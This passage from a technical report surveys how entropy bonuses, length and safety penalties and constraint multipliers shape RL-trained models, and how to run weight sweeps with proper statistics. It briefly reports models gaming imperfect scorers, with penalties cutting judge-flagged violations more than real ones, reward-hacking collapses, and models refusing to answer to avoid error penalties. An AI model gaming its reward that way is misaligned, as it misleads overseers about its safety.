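The gain over the tuned coefficient is large, but Jin and colleagues saw no similar benefit from a simpler adaptive bonus on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Their bonus turns on whenever entropy falls below a chosen level. With a level of 0.2, entropy was 0.20 and average accuracy on maths was 43.1%. With a level of 0.37, entropy was 0.31 and accuracy was 45.4%. Three runs of ordinary GRPO, which differed in the number of updates per batch, had entropies of 0.12 or less and accuracies between 44.1% and 45.0%. The adaptive bonus controlled entropy without clearly changing accuracy. The two papers use different models and training data, either of which could explain the disagreement.

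Shen's method also clamps the entropy bonus, which means it leaves out the least probable tokens (a third of them in the main experiment) and measures entropy only among the rest. It adjusts the coefficient to keep this entropy within a set range. The method averaged 46.8% on the first model, compared with 45.2% for the ordinary fixed bonus, and 64.4% compared with 62.5% on a second model. When Shen kept the clamping but fixed the coefficient, test scores were similar, but entropy and answer length rose sharply and the model repeated its reasoning. The clamping probably accounts for most of the gain in accuracy, and the adaptive coefficient for the shorter answers.

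*Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty on the squared difference between current and initial entropy, counting only the likely tokens at the most uncertain positions. Average accuracy was 46.1%, compared with 44.5% for the ordinary bonus. The penalty pushes entropy toward its initial value from above or below, so increasing its weight should bring entropy closer to that value rather than always raising it.

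Developers who use an adaptive coefficient still have to choose a target entropy. When Zhang and colleagues varied the target, accuracy was highest at 40% of the initial entropy and fell at targets of 30% or lower and at targets above 80%.

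## What happens when length penalties, safety penalties and constraint multipliers are raised?

Raising one of these penalties usually reduces what it penalises. The clearest evidence comes from constrained training, where safety costs fell steadily as researchers raised a fixed multiplier. Most of the failures below affect something else, such as accuracy or training stability. In the two language-model cases where large penalties failed badly, the papers don't report how often the penalised behaviour occurred at the high settings, so they can't show that it increased.

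### Length penalties and accuracy

In several runs described earlier, answers got shorter as the weight on brevity increased, and in Lu and Jiang's work they shrank to two useless tokens. At more workable lengths, accuracy depends on length in a less obvious way.

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained three small models on maths problems, and one of them on code as well, with length penalties of various strengths. This gave them families of models whose average answers differed in length. All three models had runs with the Adaptive Length Penalty, which uses the reward

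$$R=\text{correct}-\beta\,L\,\max\!\big(a,\tfrac{1}{16}\big)$$

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, L is the number of tokens in the answer, and a is the share of the model's answers to that problem that are right. The penalty is therefore stronger on easy problems. The researchers sampled 16 answers per problem in training, which explains the minimum of 1/16.

In many of the families, accuracy was highest at an intermediate length. On the 2024 AIME problems, the best penalised version of Qwen3-4B-Base was right 24.7% of the time with answers of about 6,600 tokens, compared with 19.5% and over 12,000 tokens without a penalty. These figures come from 64 responses to each problem, so the sampling error of each is at most about one point, but each setting had only one reported training run. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B also peaked at an intermediate length on all four maths benchmarks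 and on code.

On the 2025 AIME problems, however, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base rose with length almost throughout, from 13.3% to 21.5%, and that of Qwen3-1.7B rose from 27.4% to 35.6%. Nohara and colleagues suggest that these problems are harder, so even the longest answers were not too long.

They also tested two simple explanations for the peak. Models with a strong penalty still did worse when every model had the same computing time, so processing fewer tokens in training doesn't seem to explain their results. Doubling the evaluation's limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens also left the pattern unchanged, so the longest answers don't seem to fail because they are cut off.

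### Why the most common answer keeps improving

The accuracy figures above are averages over sampled answers. Nohara and colleagues also measured how often the model's most common answer to a problem is right. This rate kept rising with length in settings where average accuracy had levelled off or begun to fall.

The two measures can diverge because average accuracy has two parts:

$$\text{accuracy}=M\,p+(1-M)\,c$$

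M is the share of problems on which the most common answer is right, and p is the average share of samples that give this answer on those problems. On the remaining problems, c is the average share of samples that are right.

Suppose a model with short answers has an M of 60%, a p of 90% and a c of 5%. Its accuracy is 54% + 2% = 56%. A model with longer answers has an M of 70%, but its samples agree less, so p is 75%. With the same c, its accuracy is 52.5% + 1.5% = 54%. The second model's most common answer is right on more problems, but any one attempt is less likely to be right.

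The measurements fit this account. For Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the share of samples that differed from the most common answer rose steadily with length. For the other two models, this share was lowest near the length with the highest average accuracy and rose on both sides. Very short responses gave scattered answers because the model did not strongly favor any answer, and the most common one was often wrong. Answers were also scattered when responses were very long, but the most common one was right more often than at shorter lengths.

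The best penalty therefore depends on how people will use the model. If users see a single answer, a moderately strong penalty may give the highest accuracy. If the system samples many answers and takes the most common one, a weaker penalty is likely to be better, though the extra tokens cost more. Length itself may not cause the scatter, because the researchers varied the penalty, which could make answers more consistent in some other way while also shortening them.

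### Does a stronger length penalty always shorten answers?

Nohara and colleagues plot accuracy against length, not against penalty strength, so their graphs can't show a reversal in length. The reward formula suggests that the response to β could be uneven. If all 16 answers to an easy problem are correct, their rewards differ only through β times their length, so dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels β, as in the earlier examples. Going from no penalty to a very small one could therefore have a larger effect than any later increase, unless the code discards groups in which every answer is correct.

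On problems with both correct and wrong answers, β does matter, and a large value can make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one. With β at 0.0001 and three quarters of the answers correct, a correct answer scores lower than a wrong one that is more than about 13,300 tokens shorter. The training limit was 16,000 tokens, so this could happen only rarely. Another penalty in the study multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor that shrinks with length but stays above zero, so a wrong answer can never score higher than a correct one.

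The first run with β at 0.0001 failed when the token probabilities computed by the training software and the sampling software suddenly diverged. A second run with the same settings finished normally, and the paper reports that one. Without the second run, the sweep would have contained an apparent collapse at this weight.

One method in the study, Group Filtered Policy Optimization, did make answers longer when it should have made them shorter. It samples 16 answers, keeps the eight shortest and trains only on those, without applying a penalty. Nohara and colleagues tried it on two models, and by late in training both were writing longer answers than with no length control. The difference was even larger on validation problems. The method's developers had reported shorter answers, so the result may depend on the setup.

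The researchers think the filter removes a useful signal, because training then never penalises long wrong answers. The filter may also do direct harm, since when training makes a short wrong answer less probable, some of that probability can shift to the long answers the filter excluded. This is a failure in the target quantity itself, but the evidence comes from comparing one filter setting with no filter, not from a weight sweep.

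The problem wasn't visible in the training log at first, because the code removed the eight longest answers before averaging the lengths. The method therefore appeared to shorten answers early in training even though it hadn't.

### Fixed penalties on unsafe behaviour

In *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to act as a therapist in conversations with simulated patients. A larger language model rated each conversation from 0 to 1 on nine therapeutic skills and flagged four kinds of safety violation, such as failing to respond to a crisis. The reward was the sum of the skill ratings minus a penalty for each violation. The researchers tried penalties of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0.

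Before training, the average violation rate across the four kinds of violation was 0.38. It rose to 0.43 after training with no penalty and fell to 0.13 with a penalty of 0.1. The model mishandled a crisis in 70% of conversations without the penalty and 10% with it. The average skill rating was also slightly higher with the penalty, at 0.59 against 0.53, so there was no visible trade-off.

Training often became unstable with the safety penalty at 0.2 and 1.0, and Huang and colleagues chose 0.1. They give no violation rates for the two higher penalties in their description of the sweep, so the model may have committed more violations at those settings, committed fewer, or stopped learning anything. The sweep shows that a small penalty works and that larger ones can disrupt training, but it does not show that a larger penalty makes a model less safe.

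Huang and colleagues say that larger penalties often made the total reward negative early in training, which disrupted the updates. The published figures don't quite fit this explanation. The untrained model's nine skill ratings add up to about 1.4 and it averaged 1.5 violations per conversation, so a penalty of 0.2 per violation would lower the average reward only to about 1.1. If the code averages the skill ratings instead of adding them, the starting reward would be about 0.01 at a penalty of 0.1 and −0.14 at 0.2, which would match their account. In that case, the penalty was nine times as large relative to skill as the written formula implies.

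A negative reward shouldn't matter in itself, since GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. Noise in the violation flags is another possible cause. In a separate test, expert ratings agreed with only 61 of the judge's 129 flags. The larger the penalty, the more a false flag can change which conversations are reinforced in each group of four.

A penalty applied through an imperfect detector can also reduce detected misconduct more than actual misconduct. Here, violations fell to 0.13 according to the judge but only to 0.20 according to human experts.

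*RLNVR*, the paper on social-media posts discussed earlier, describes how its developers added successive penalties while training a model with only half a billion parameters. By about step 100 of the first long run, all eight of the model's outputs for an article were the same bare headline and link. Identical outputs produce no update, so the model was stuck. The developers added a penalty for similar outputs, and the model began repeating phrases within each output. They then added a penalty for repetition, and the echoing described earlier began.

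Each new penalty seems to have moved the model to the next behaviour with a low penalty. This doesn't fully explain echoing, which already had a penalty of 0.2 to 0.3. Echoing might still have had the lowest total penalty if posts with more original content risked several penalties at once. The paper gives the largest possible total before the developers reduced the penalties as 0.85 in one place and 2.8 in another. The 2.8 figure is more plausible, since the paper also gives 0.85 as the total after the reduction.

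The developers recommend keeping the largest total penalty below half of a typical positive reward. Their own reduced penalties can still add up to more than a typical positive reward, which breaks this rule. The paper doesn't report how often the model echoed its prompt at different penalty sizes, so the advice is based on debugging experience rather than a sweep.

### How a constraint multiplier adjusts itself

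Choosing a fixed penalty is difficult, so developers often choose a limit instead and let training find the penalty. If C is the average safety cost and d is the limit, the aim is to maximise reward while keeping C at or below d. The penalty weight λ is called a constraint multiplier, or Lagrange multiplier. After each round of training, the usual rule changes it to

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;\lambda_k+\eta\,(C_k-d)\big)$$

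The multiplier rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it, at a speed set by η. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, compares the multiplier to a price for breaking the constraint. If the price reacts too slowly, the model keeps violating the limit, and if it reacts too aggressively, the model becomes overcautious.

A simplified model explains why the rule overshoots. Let x be the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit, and let m be the amount by which the multiplier exceeds the value at which reward and penalty balance. Training changes the policy gradually, so suppose that an excess multiplier pushes the cost down at a rate of a·m. The multiplier itself grows at a rate of η·x. Combining the two gives

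$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-a\,m,\qquad \frac{dm}{dt}=\eta\,x\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \frac{d^2x}{dt^2}=-a\,\eta\,x$$

This is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction, so the cost swings above and below its limit indefinitely. The multiplier rises while the cost is above the limit and peaks when the cost returns to the limit. By then the multiplier is far too large, and it drives the cost well below the limit. The multiplier then falls too far in the same way, and the violations return.

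Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as a familiar problem in control engineering. Engineers call the usual rule integral control because it responds only to the accumulated error. Stooke and colleagues turned it into a PID (proportional, integral and derivative) controller by adding a proportional term, which responds to the current excess, and a derivative term, which responds to how fast the cost is rising.

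In the simplified model, adding a proportional term K·x to the multiplier changes the equation to

$$\frac{d^2x}{dt^2}=-a\,K\,\frac{dx}{dt}-a\,\eta\,x$$

The new term damps the swings. The derivative term lets the multiplier respond while the cost is still rising towards the limit.

The remedy has had mixed results. In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) compared the two rules on four tasks in which a simulated robot must move around without hitting things. They left out the derivative term. The table gives the percentage of time steps with a cost above the limit, counted from when the robot first met the limit.

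| Task | Usual rule | With proportional term |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 44.7 | 17.3 |
| Goal | 47.3 | Never met the limit |
| Button | 24.4 | 26.6 |
| Push | 20.8 | 2.2 |

The multiplier changed more smoothly with the proportional term on all four tasks, but the settings make this a poor test of the idea. Both of the controller's coefficients were 0.0001, while the step size of the usual rule was 0.035. According to the paper's formulas, a cost 35 above the limit would raise the multiplier by about 1.2 per update under the usual rule. Under the controller, the proportional term would add only 0.0035, and the accumulated term would grow by 0.0035 at each update. Some of the smoothness may therefore come from the controller reacting very slowly, which would also explain why the robot never met the limit on the Goal task.

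*Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between a PID controller and the usual rule, even after extensive tuning. When a simulated car had to reach a goal, its average safety cost was 13.7 with the PID controller and 16.7 with the usual rule, but the worst 1% of episodes had costs of at least 83 with the PID controller and at least 64 with the usual rule. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say both kinds of rule still oscillate and respond late. They propose a controller that also compensates for disturbances, and report up to 74% fewer violations.

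A run can oscillate and still meet its limit on average. Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026), in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, prove this for a version of the usual rule with a maximum multiplier. Each update adds an amount proportional to the excess cost to the multiplier, so if the multiplier never reaches its maximum, the total excess has an upper bound however long the run lasts. The average recorded cost must then approach the limit or fall below it. This does not guarantee that the model meets the limit at any particular moment, including when training stops.

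The feedback also makes it hard to learn a multiplier's effect from a run that adjusts it. In the spring model, the cost and the multiplier move in the same direction for half of each cycle. For example, both rise just after the cost exceeds its limit. Someone who plotted cost against the multiplier for that part of the run might conclude that a larger penalty causes more violations, when the violations are causing the larger penalty.

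### What happens when the multiplier is fixed?

Sweeps with a fixed multiplier avoid this problem. Spoor and colleagues trained robots with 25 fixed multipliers on each of the four tasks, using ten random seeds for each setting. The largest multiplier was between 2 and 8, depending on the task, and a multiplier of zero gave ordinary PPO. As the multiplier rose, the average cost fell steadily on every task. The robots' reward also fell, so this is an ordinary trade-off.

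These are among the best sweeps of any objective weight in the literature, because they test many closely spaced settings and use enough seeds to average out much of the random variation. The results are consistent with the earlier proof that a cost should fall as its weight rises. The published curves are smoothed, which could hide a small reversal between neighbouring settings, but not a large and lasting one. All four tasks involve similar kinds of collision avoidance, so other kinds of cost may respond differently.

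The best multiplier varied between tasks, and the reward kept dropping as the multiplier rose above it. Spoor and colleagues did not rescale rewards and costs to a common range, so some of the variation may only reflect the units of each task.

*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a smaller sweep of five fixed multipliers, using a simulated drone that learns from a fixed set of recordings. The paper numbers the multipliers from 0 to 4, apparently from smallest to largest. The table gives the drone's cost divided by the limit, so any value up to 1 is acceptable.

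| Cost limit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 18.18 | 16.52 | 2.47 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Middle | 4.54 | 4.33 | 2.80 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Loosest | 2.27 | 2.21 | 1.88 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The cost never rises from one setting to the next, but it changes little between the first two multipliers and falls steeply later. According to the paper, the drone ignored the constraint when multipliers were small and sacrificed reward when they were large. A developer who tried only the first two settings could easily conclude that the penalty doesn't work.

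*TherapyGym* reports a change in the same direction for language models between penalties of 0 and 0.1, although it measured violations at only those two settings. The penalties for wrong answers discussed earlier also reduced errors, even when the model did so by refusing to answer.

A fixed multiplier can still give a worse result than an adjustable one. Spoor and colleagues found that the usual rule for updating the multiplier did about as well as the best fixed value on the Circle and Goal tasks, and earned more reward on Button and Push. With the adjustable multiplier, the robot learned to earn reward first and to be careful later, whereas a fixed penalty made it cautious from the start. The path the weight follows during training can therefore matter as well as its final value, as it did for the honesty rewards that Bottman and Oblomkov lowered partway through training.

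### When the cost is only an estimate

Many systems apply the multiplier to a learned prediction of the constrained quantity instead of the quantity itself. A larger multiplier then lowers the prediction, but the actual quantity may not fall.

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, study a case that is simple enough to solve exactly. Their multiplier acts while the trained policy is in use, without changing the network. If ĉ(A) is the predicted cost of an action A, the adjusted policy is

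$$\pi_\lambda(A)\;\propto\;\pi(A)\,\exp\!\big(-\lambda\,\hat c(A)\big)$$

This has the same form as the exact solution with a KL penalty given earlier in the report, so the average predicted cost never increases as λ rises.

Kwon and colleagues point out that this guarantee assumes the policy's history stays the same, even though different actions lead to different situations. They also note that it covers only the next step, so a robot that swerves to avoid a small immediate cost may end up on a route with larger costs later. In their experiments on five simulated tasks, adding the adjustable multiplier lowered average cost on all five and average reward on four.

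The shape of the prediction matters when the multiplier is large. For continuous actions, such as the force on a joint, the predicted cost in each dimension is b + gA + ½κA², where κ can be zero or positive. If the original policy has mean μ and variance v, the adjusted policy's mean is

$$\frac{\mu/v-\lambda\,g}{1/v+\lambda\,\kappa}$$

When κ is positive, the predicted cost has a minimum at A = −g/κ, and a very large multiplier λ moves the policy there. If κ is zero, the predicted cost is linear with no lower bound, and the mean, μ − λvg, keeps moving away from μ as λ grows.

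The next table works through an example in which μ is 0, the standard deviation is 0.2, b is 1 and g is 0.5.

| Multiplier | Mean action, κ = 0.5 | Mean action, κ = 0 | Predicted cost of that action, κ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | −0.17 | −0.2 | 0.9 |
| 100 | −0.67 | −2 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −0.95 | −20 | −9.0 |

The predicted cost falls at every step in the last column, as guaranteed. But a cost of −9 is meaningless if real costs can't be negative, and an action of −20 is a hundred standard deviations away from anything the original policy would normally do. If the motor accepts only values between −1 and 1, the robot will push as hard as it can in one direction whatever the situation, and its real cost could be higher than before. This failure follows from the formula and is not one of the paper's experimental results. Kwon and colleagues cap the multiplier at a value they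 set in advance for each type of task, which would also limit the damage.

A language model trained against a learned harm score could run into the same problem. If the score has no lower bound, a large multiplier can push training toward strange outputs with extremely negative scores instead of outputs that are merely harmless.

Simsir and colleagues avoid unbounded predictions by estimating a quantity between 0 and 1 that combines the chance of a future violation with how soon it would happen. They multiply this estimate by the adjustable multiplier and a fixed coefficient, then subtract the result from the reward. An action can therefore gain only a limited amount at each step by looking safe. When they replaced the estimate with an ordinary prediction of total future cost, a simulated car reached its goals less successfully and committed more violations. The two estimates also treat timing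 and repeated violations differently, so the bound may not explain the worse results.

They also tried applying the penalty in a different place. Their policy learns by proposing several actions and imitating the ones with the highest predicted reward, and in this version the multiplier directly lowered the weight on actions that looked unsafe. Reward fell sharply on two of the three tasks and never recovered on one of them. On the third, a running task, reward was higher and the cost stayed close to its limit.

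## How should a weight sweep be run and analysed?

Most of the sweeps described so far used one training run per weight, so a single unlucky run could have produced an apparent reversal. To tell a real reversal from chance, a developer needs several runs at each weight, a full log of every term and a suitable statistical test. Six weights with four runs each, or 24 runs, is a sensible starting point.

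### Choosing the weights

The sweep should include a weight of zero, because only a run without the term shows whether the term does anything. The other weights should lie on both sides of the default, each about three times the one before. If the default is 0.1, a good set is 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Equal steps of 0.2 between 0 and 1 would skip every weight between 0 and 0.2, where the effect can change sharply. In one of the entropy experiments, a coefficient of 0.001 was harmless but 0.005 made entropy explode.

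Keeping the other weights fixed during the sweep is usually better than rescaling them, because the proof that raising a term's weight cannot lower that term then applies. If the weights must sum to one, raising the tested weight w also effectively strengthens the KL penalty, as explained earlier. Multiplying the KL coefficient by 1 − w corrects for this, so the proof applies again. Any entropy coefficient needs the same correction.

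The correction removes the reversal in the earlier example with two outputs, A and B. If the KL coefficient falls from 0.5 to 0.125 as the weight on g rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the mean of g rises from 0.084 to 0.090 instead of falling.

### How many runs per weight?

A seed is the number that determines a program's random choices, such as the order of the prompts and which outputs are sampled. Repeating a run with new seeds shows how much the result varies when the objective weights stay the same.

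Results sometimes vary little between seeds. *MLToolBench* (2026), which trains a 35-billion-parameter model to carry out machine-learning projects, tested two training methods with three seeds each, and the success rates had standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.0 percentage points. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which trains models to write code, also used three seeds. The standard deviation of accuracy was about 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.5 or less for a 32-billion-parameter model.

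Other runs vary far more. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times with the same recipe and found a standard deviation of 4.4 points, which was larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe that the paper tested. All three models reasoned entirely in Greek, as intended, but the share of outputs without the required answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. Because the variation depends on the quantity measured, a developer has to measure it for the target quantity.

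Three runs give only a rough estimate of this variation. The 95% interval around the estimated standard deviation of 4.4 points runs from 2.3 to 27.7. If the standard deviation is the same at every weight, a developer can combine the estimates from the whole sweep, but that assumption fails if runs collapse at only some weights.

The next table gives the smallest difference between two weights' averages that an ordinary two-sided t-test would call significant at the 5% level.

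| Standard deviation between runs | Three runs per weight | Five runs per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2.3 points | 1.5 points |
| 4.4 points | 10.0 points | 6.4 points |

Testing each model on more prompts cannot replace these extra runs. In the process-model experiment, a test over 105 descriptions found highly significant differences between runs with the same reward weights.

To avoid biased comparisons, the developer should score the final checkpoint of every run, as *MLToolBench* does. Picking the best checkpoint by its test results could hide a collapse late in training. The developer should also rerun any suspicious weight with new seeds, because the lowest of six averages is probably low partly by chance.

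### What to log

The log should contain the value of every term before it is weighted, averaged over all outputs at every step, including the KL divergence and the entropy even when their coefficients are zero. It also helps to record how often all the outputs in a group have the same score on a term, because these ties may explain a plateau.

Averages over selected outputs can be misleading, as in the length experiment whose log left out the longest answers. A measure that covers only some of the prompts can also mislead. Bottman and Oblomkov point out that a model could detect every buggy program by calling all programs buggy, so they also report the model's verdicts on correct programs.

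### When runs either collapse or survive

Suppose four runs at one weight score 62, 61, 63 and 62, and four runs at another score 83, 81, 82 and 2. Both sets average 62, but the first weight reliably produces a mediocre model, while the second usually produces a good model and occasionally a collapsed one. No run at the second weight scores near the average. The developer should therefore report the share of runs that collapse and the scores of the runs that don't.

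The developer should define collapse before looking at the results. Bottman and Oblomkov count a run as collapsed if honesty is at most 20% at the last evaluation, as surviving if it is at least 60%, and as undecided in between. The undecided category matters near their honesty threshold, where runs with the same weights ended far apart in honesty. Training undecided runs for longer may settle them. The developer can count any that remain undecided first as collapsed and then as surviving, to see whether the conclusion changes.

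Fisher's exact test compares the number of collapses at two weights. Suppose all three runs collapse at one weight and none of three collapse at another. If the weight made no difference, the three collapses could fall among the six runs in 20 equally likely ways. Two of these put all the collapses at the same weight, so the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. This is the most extreme split possible, so three runs per weight can't give a significant result at the usual 5% level.

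With four runs at each of two weights, there are 70 ways to place four collapses among the eight runs. In two of these, all four collapses occur at the same weight, so that outcome has a two-sided p-value of 2/70, or 0.029. If three of the four runs collapse at one weight and none collapse at the other, the p-value is 0.14, which is not significant. With five runs per weight, four collapses against none is still significant, with a p-value of 0.048.

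Even if a weight makes half of all runs collapse, four runs will all survive one time in 16, so the absence of collapses is limited evidence that a weight is stable. These p-values are valid only if the developer chose the two weights in advance. Six weights form 15 pairs, so picking the most different pair greatly increases the chance of a false positive. Repeating the chosen pair with new seeds avoids this problem.

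### Testing whether a curve turns

When runs vary smoothly instead of collapsing, a common test for non-monotonicity is to fit a quadratic curve, y = a + bx + cx², and check whether c is significantly negative. But c can also be negative when scores rise and then level off without falling. Suppose the average scores at six evenly spaced settings are 50, 70, 80, 82, 83 and 83. These scores never fall, but the best-fitting quadratic peaks between the fourth and fifth settings, then drops from 85.1 at the fifth to 81.3 at the sixth.

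Responses to a weight often rise steeply and then level off. Simonsohn's *Two-lines* (2017) found that under realistic conditions the quadratic test can detect a turn every time for a curve that only rises, such as a logarithm. Lind and Mehlum's *With or Without U?* derives a stricter version that tests for the turn itself, but Simonsohn objects that it is valid only if the true curve is quadratic. Simonsohn's *Bending Over Backwards* (2025) describes a published study in which creativity appeared to peak at moderate use of AI. A steep rise at low use had forced the quadratic to bend down at high use, and a test without this flaw gave a p-value of 0.81.

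That test fits two straight lines, one to the low values of x and one to the high values. Simonsohn's 2018 paper *Two Lines* presents it in full, and the code in Simonsohn's *R/twolines.R* carries it out as follows when checking for a rise and then a fall:

1. Fit a flexible smooth curve and find its highest point, ignoring the lowest and highest tenths of the x values.
2. Mark the flat region around the peak, where the curve plus one standard error is above the peak's height.
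3. Split the data in the middle of this region, fit a line to each side, and measure how statistically strong each slope is.
4. Move the split within the region to give more data to the weaker line. Simonsohn calls this the Robin Hood procedure.
5. Fit the two lines again. The test finds a turn if the slopes have opposite signs and each has a p-value below 0.05.

The lines don't have to meet at the split, because they only estimate the average slope on each side. Forcing them to meet would let data on one side influence the slope on the other.

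The original two-lines test could give false positives when the data were noisier on one side of the split, which matters for weight sweeps. Yair Heller found a case in which about 20% of its results were false positives for this reason. Simonsohn fixed this with standard errors that allow for unequal noise. *Post-publication review succeeds again! (Two-lines edition.)* (2017), on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, recounts the exchange. Gelman doubts that significance tests are the right tool for this problem. In a comment, Dean Eckles adds that the evidence for the method comes from simulations rather than a proof.

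Another approach is to fit the best curve that never falls and check whether an unrestricted curve fits much better. With a handful of weights, the unrestricted curve is just the average at each weight. To get the curve that never falls, the developer finds neighbouring averages where the second is lower than the first, replaces them with their combined average, and repeats this until no average is lower than the one before it.

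*Testing nonparametric shape restrictions* (Komarova and Hidalgo, 2019) develops a general test of this kind for smooth curves and uses simulated data sets to find the p-value when samples are small. *Decomposition with Monotone B-splines* (2024) reviews several older tests. One of them has trouble when the true curve has flat stretches, which would make it a poor choice for a sweep with a plateau.

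### A worked example

In this invented sweep, a developer rewards answers that cite a source and measures the percentage of held-out answers that do so. The developer keeps the other weights fixed and does four runs at each value of the citation weight.

| Weight | Four runs | Average | Rising-only fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41, 38, 40, 41 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.01 | 52, 49, 53, 50 | 51 | 51 |
| 0.03 | 63, 60, 61, 64 | 62 | 62 |
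| 0.1 | 66, 70, 67, 69 | 68 | 63.3 |
| 0.3 | 64, 61, 66, 61 | 63 | 63.3 |
| 1 | 59, 56, 61, 60 | 59 | 63.3 |

The developer numbers the weights from 0 to 5 for the two-lines test because a logarithmic scale can't include zero. This numbering changes the slopes but can't turn a rising curve into a falling one. The peak at 0.1 is so clear that the split can't be moved from that weight. Citations rise by 9.5 points per step up to 0.1 (standard error 0.5) and fall by 4.5 points per step from there on (standard error 0.8). Both slopes have p-values below 0.001, so the test detects a turn.

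The rising-only fit leads to the same conclusion. The squared distances between the runs and the average at their weight add up to 68, while their squared distances from the rising-only fit add up to 231. Dividing the difference of 163 by five degrees of freedom, and then by the variance between runs at the same weight (68/18), gives an F-statistic of 8.6. The p-value is below 0.001 in a conservative F-test, assuming normally distributed noise of the same size at every weight.

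If the last two averages had been 67 and 66, with the same variation between runs, the second slope would have been −1 with a p-value of about 0.2, and the developer could not have distinguished a small reversal from a plateau. Both tests count each training run as one observation, because treating every test answer as a separate observation would make the p-values far too small.

### When only the weight changes

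A sweep that changes only one weight can favour the default, because developers usually choose the learning rate and other settings while using the default weight. *ReBRAC-v2* (Tarasov and Katzschmann, 2026) shows how much a similar bias can matter. It studies simulated robots that learn from fixed recordings (offline reinforcement learning), so the size of the effect may differ for language models.

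The objective rewards actions with a high predicted value and penalises departures from the recorded actions. The penalty uses the likelihood of the recorded action, the squared error and the absolute error. One coefficient controls the likelihood term, and another controls both error terms.

When Tarasov and Katzschmann removed the squared error and left both coefficients unchanged, the score on a task where a humanoid robot navigates a large maze fell from 97.0 to 38.0. Retuning the coefficients raised the score to 90.8 and cut the standard deviation between runs from 32.0 to 2.3. Most of the drop therefore came from coefficients that no longer suited the objective, and the comparison at fixed coefficients overstated the importance of the squared error. The unsuitable coefficients had probably made training unreliable as well.

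Retuning also changed the ranking of the alternatives. The table gives average scores over six tasks.

| Penalties kept | Original coefficients | Retuned coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 63.7 | – |
| Squared and absolute error | 53.9 | 57.7 |
| Likelihood and squared error | 51.7 | 57.4 |
| Likelihood and absolute error | 49.1 | 59.7 |
| Likelihood only | 7.4 | 18.7 |

Of the three versions with two penalties, the one that kept the likelihood and absolute error scored lowest before retuning and highest afterwards. With the likelihood alone, the humanoid still scored zero in the maze even after retuning. Tarasov and Katzschmann caution that some versions had 16 combinations of coefficients to choose from and others only eight.

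The coefficients were chosen with one set of seeds and the final scores measured with another, to avoid rewarding lucky runs. The search took 1,152 training runs, and the final measurements took 120. Few developers could afford this for a large language model, but they can retune a few settings at the suspect weight and at the last weight before the score falls.

The original results, from a fixed recipe, show what happens when a developer changes only the weight, while the retuned results show what is possible at a given weight when the other settings suit it.

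### Finding the cause of a reversal

A few extra runs can narrow down the cause of a fall. The developer should test each change at both the suspect weight and the last weight before the fall, since a change that helps equally at both does not explain the difference between them.

| Change | If the fall disappears | If the fall remains |
|---|---|---|
| Retune the learning rate | The updates were probably too large or too small at the suspect weight | Step size is a less likely cause |
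| Stop dividing by the standard deviation | Normalisation probably distorted the weights | The cause probably lies elsewhere |
| Start from another checkpoint | The reversal depends on what the model could already do | The objective or the algorithm is a more likely cause |
| Train for longer | The fall was temporary | Training may be stuck, or the objective may favour the result |
| Score with an independent measure | The original scorer may be at fault | The behaviour itself probably got worse |

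The independent measure is a sensible first step because it needs no new training. Human raters or a different kind of scorer can judge outputs the developer already has. If the original score rises and only the independent score falls, the original score is a poor proxy. The developer can also score both models under both complete objectives, as described earlier, to check whether the optimisation failed.

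After that, continuing the existing runs takes the least extra compute, and it can show that a dip is temporary, as it was in Bottman and Oblomkov's coding runs. The gap can also close because the better run collapses later in training, as some did in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, so the developer needs to check that the suspect run improved.

Retuning the learning rate takes several new runs. If a lower rate removes the fall, the larger weight probably made the updates too big. But the lower rate may only have delayed the fall by slowing training, so the developer should compare the runs again after more steps.

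Removing the division by the standard deviation also changes the size of the updates, so this test needs a newly tuned learning rate. Otherwise, the developer can't tell whether a different result comes from removing the division itself or from the change in update size. Training may go worse overall without the division, as in the tool-calling experiment, where the model never learned the right format. The comparison is therefore useful only if training still works at the weight before the fall.

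Starting from a different checkpoint can change the outcome even when the rewards stay the same. On the harder logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov first trained the model with a generous reward for honesty. This raised the share of honest attempts that were valid from 66% to 77%, which moved pr/b from 0.92 to 1.07, past the threshold. A developer who finds this pattern can improve the starting model instead of abandoning the weight.

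## What would a paper have to report for a reversal to be visible?

Readers can see a reversal only if a paper reports a term's unweighted value at several settings of that term's weight, over all outputs and runs. Many of the papers discussed so far report a different quantity, such as overall accuracy.

### Current practice

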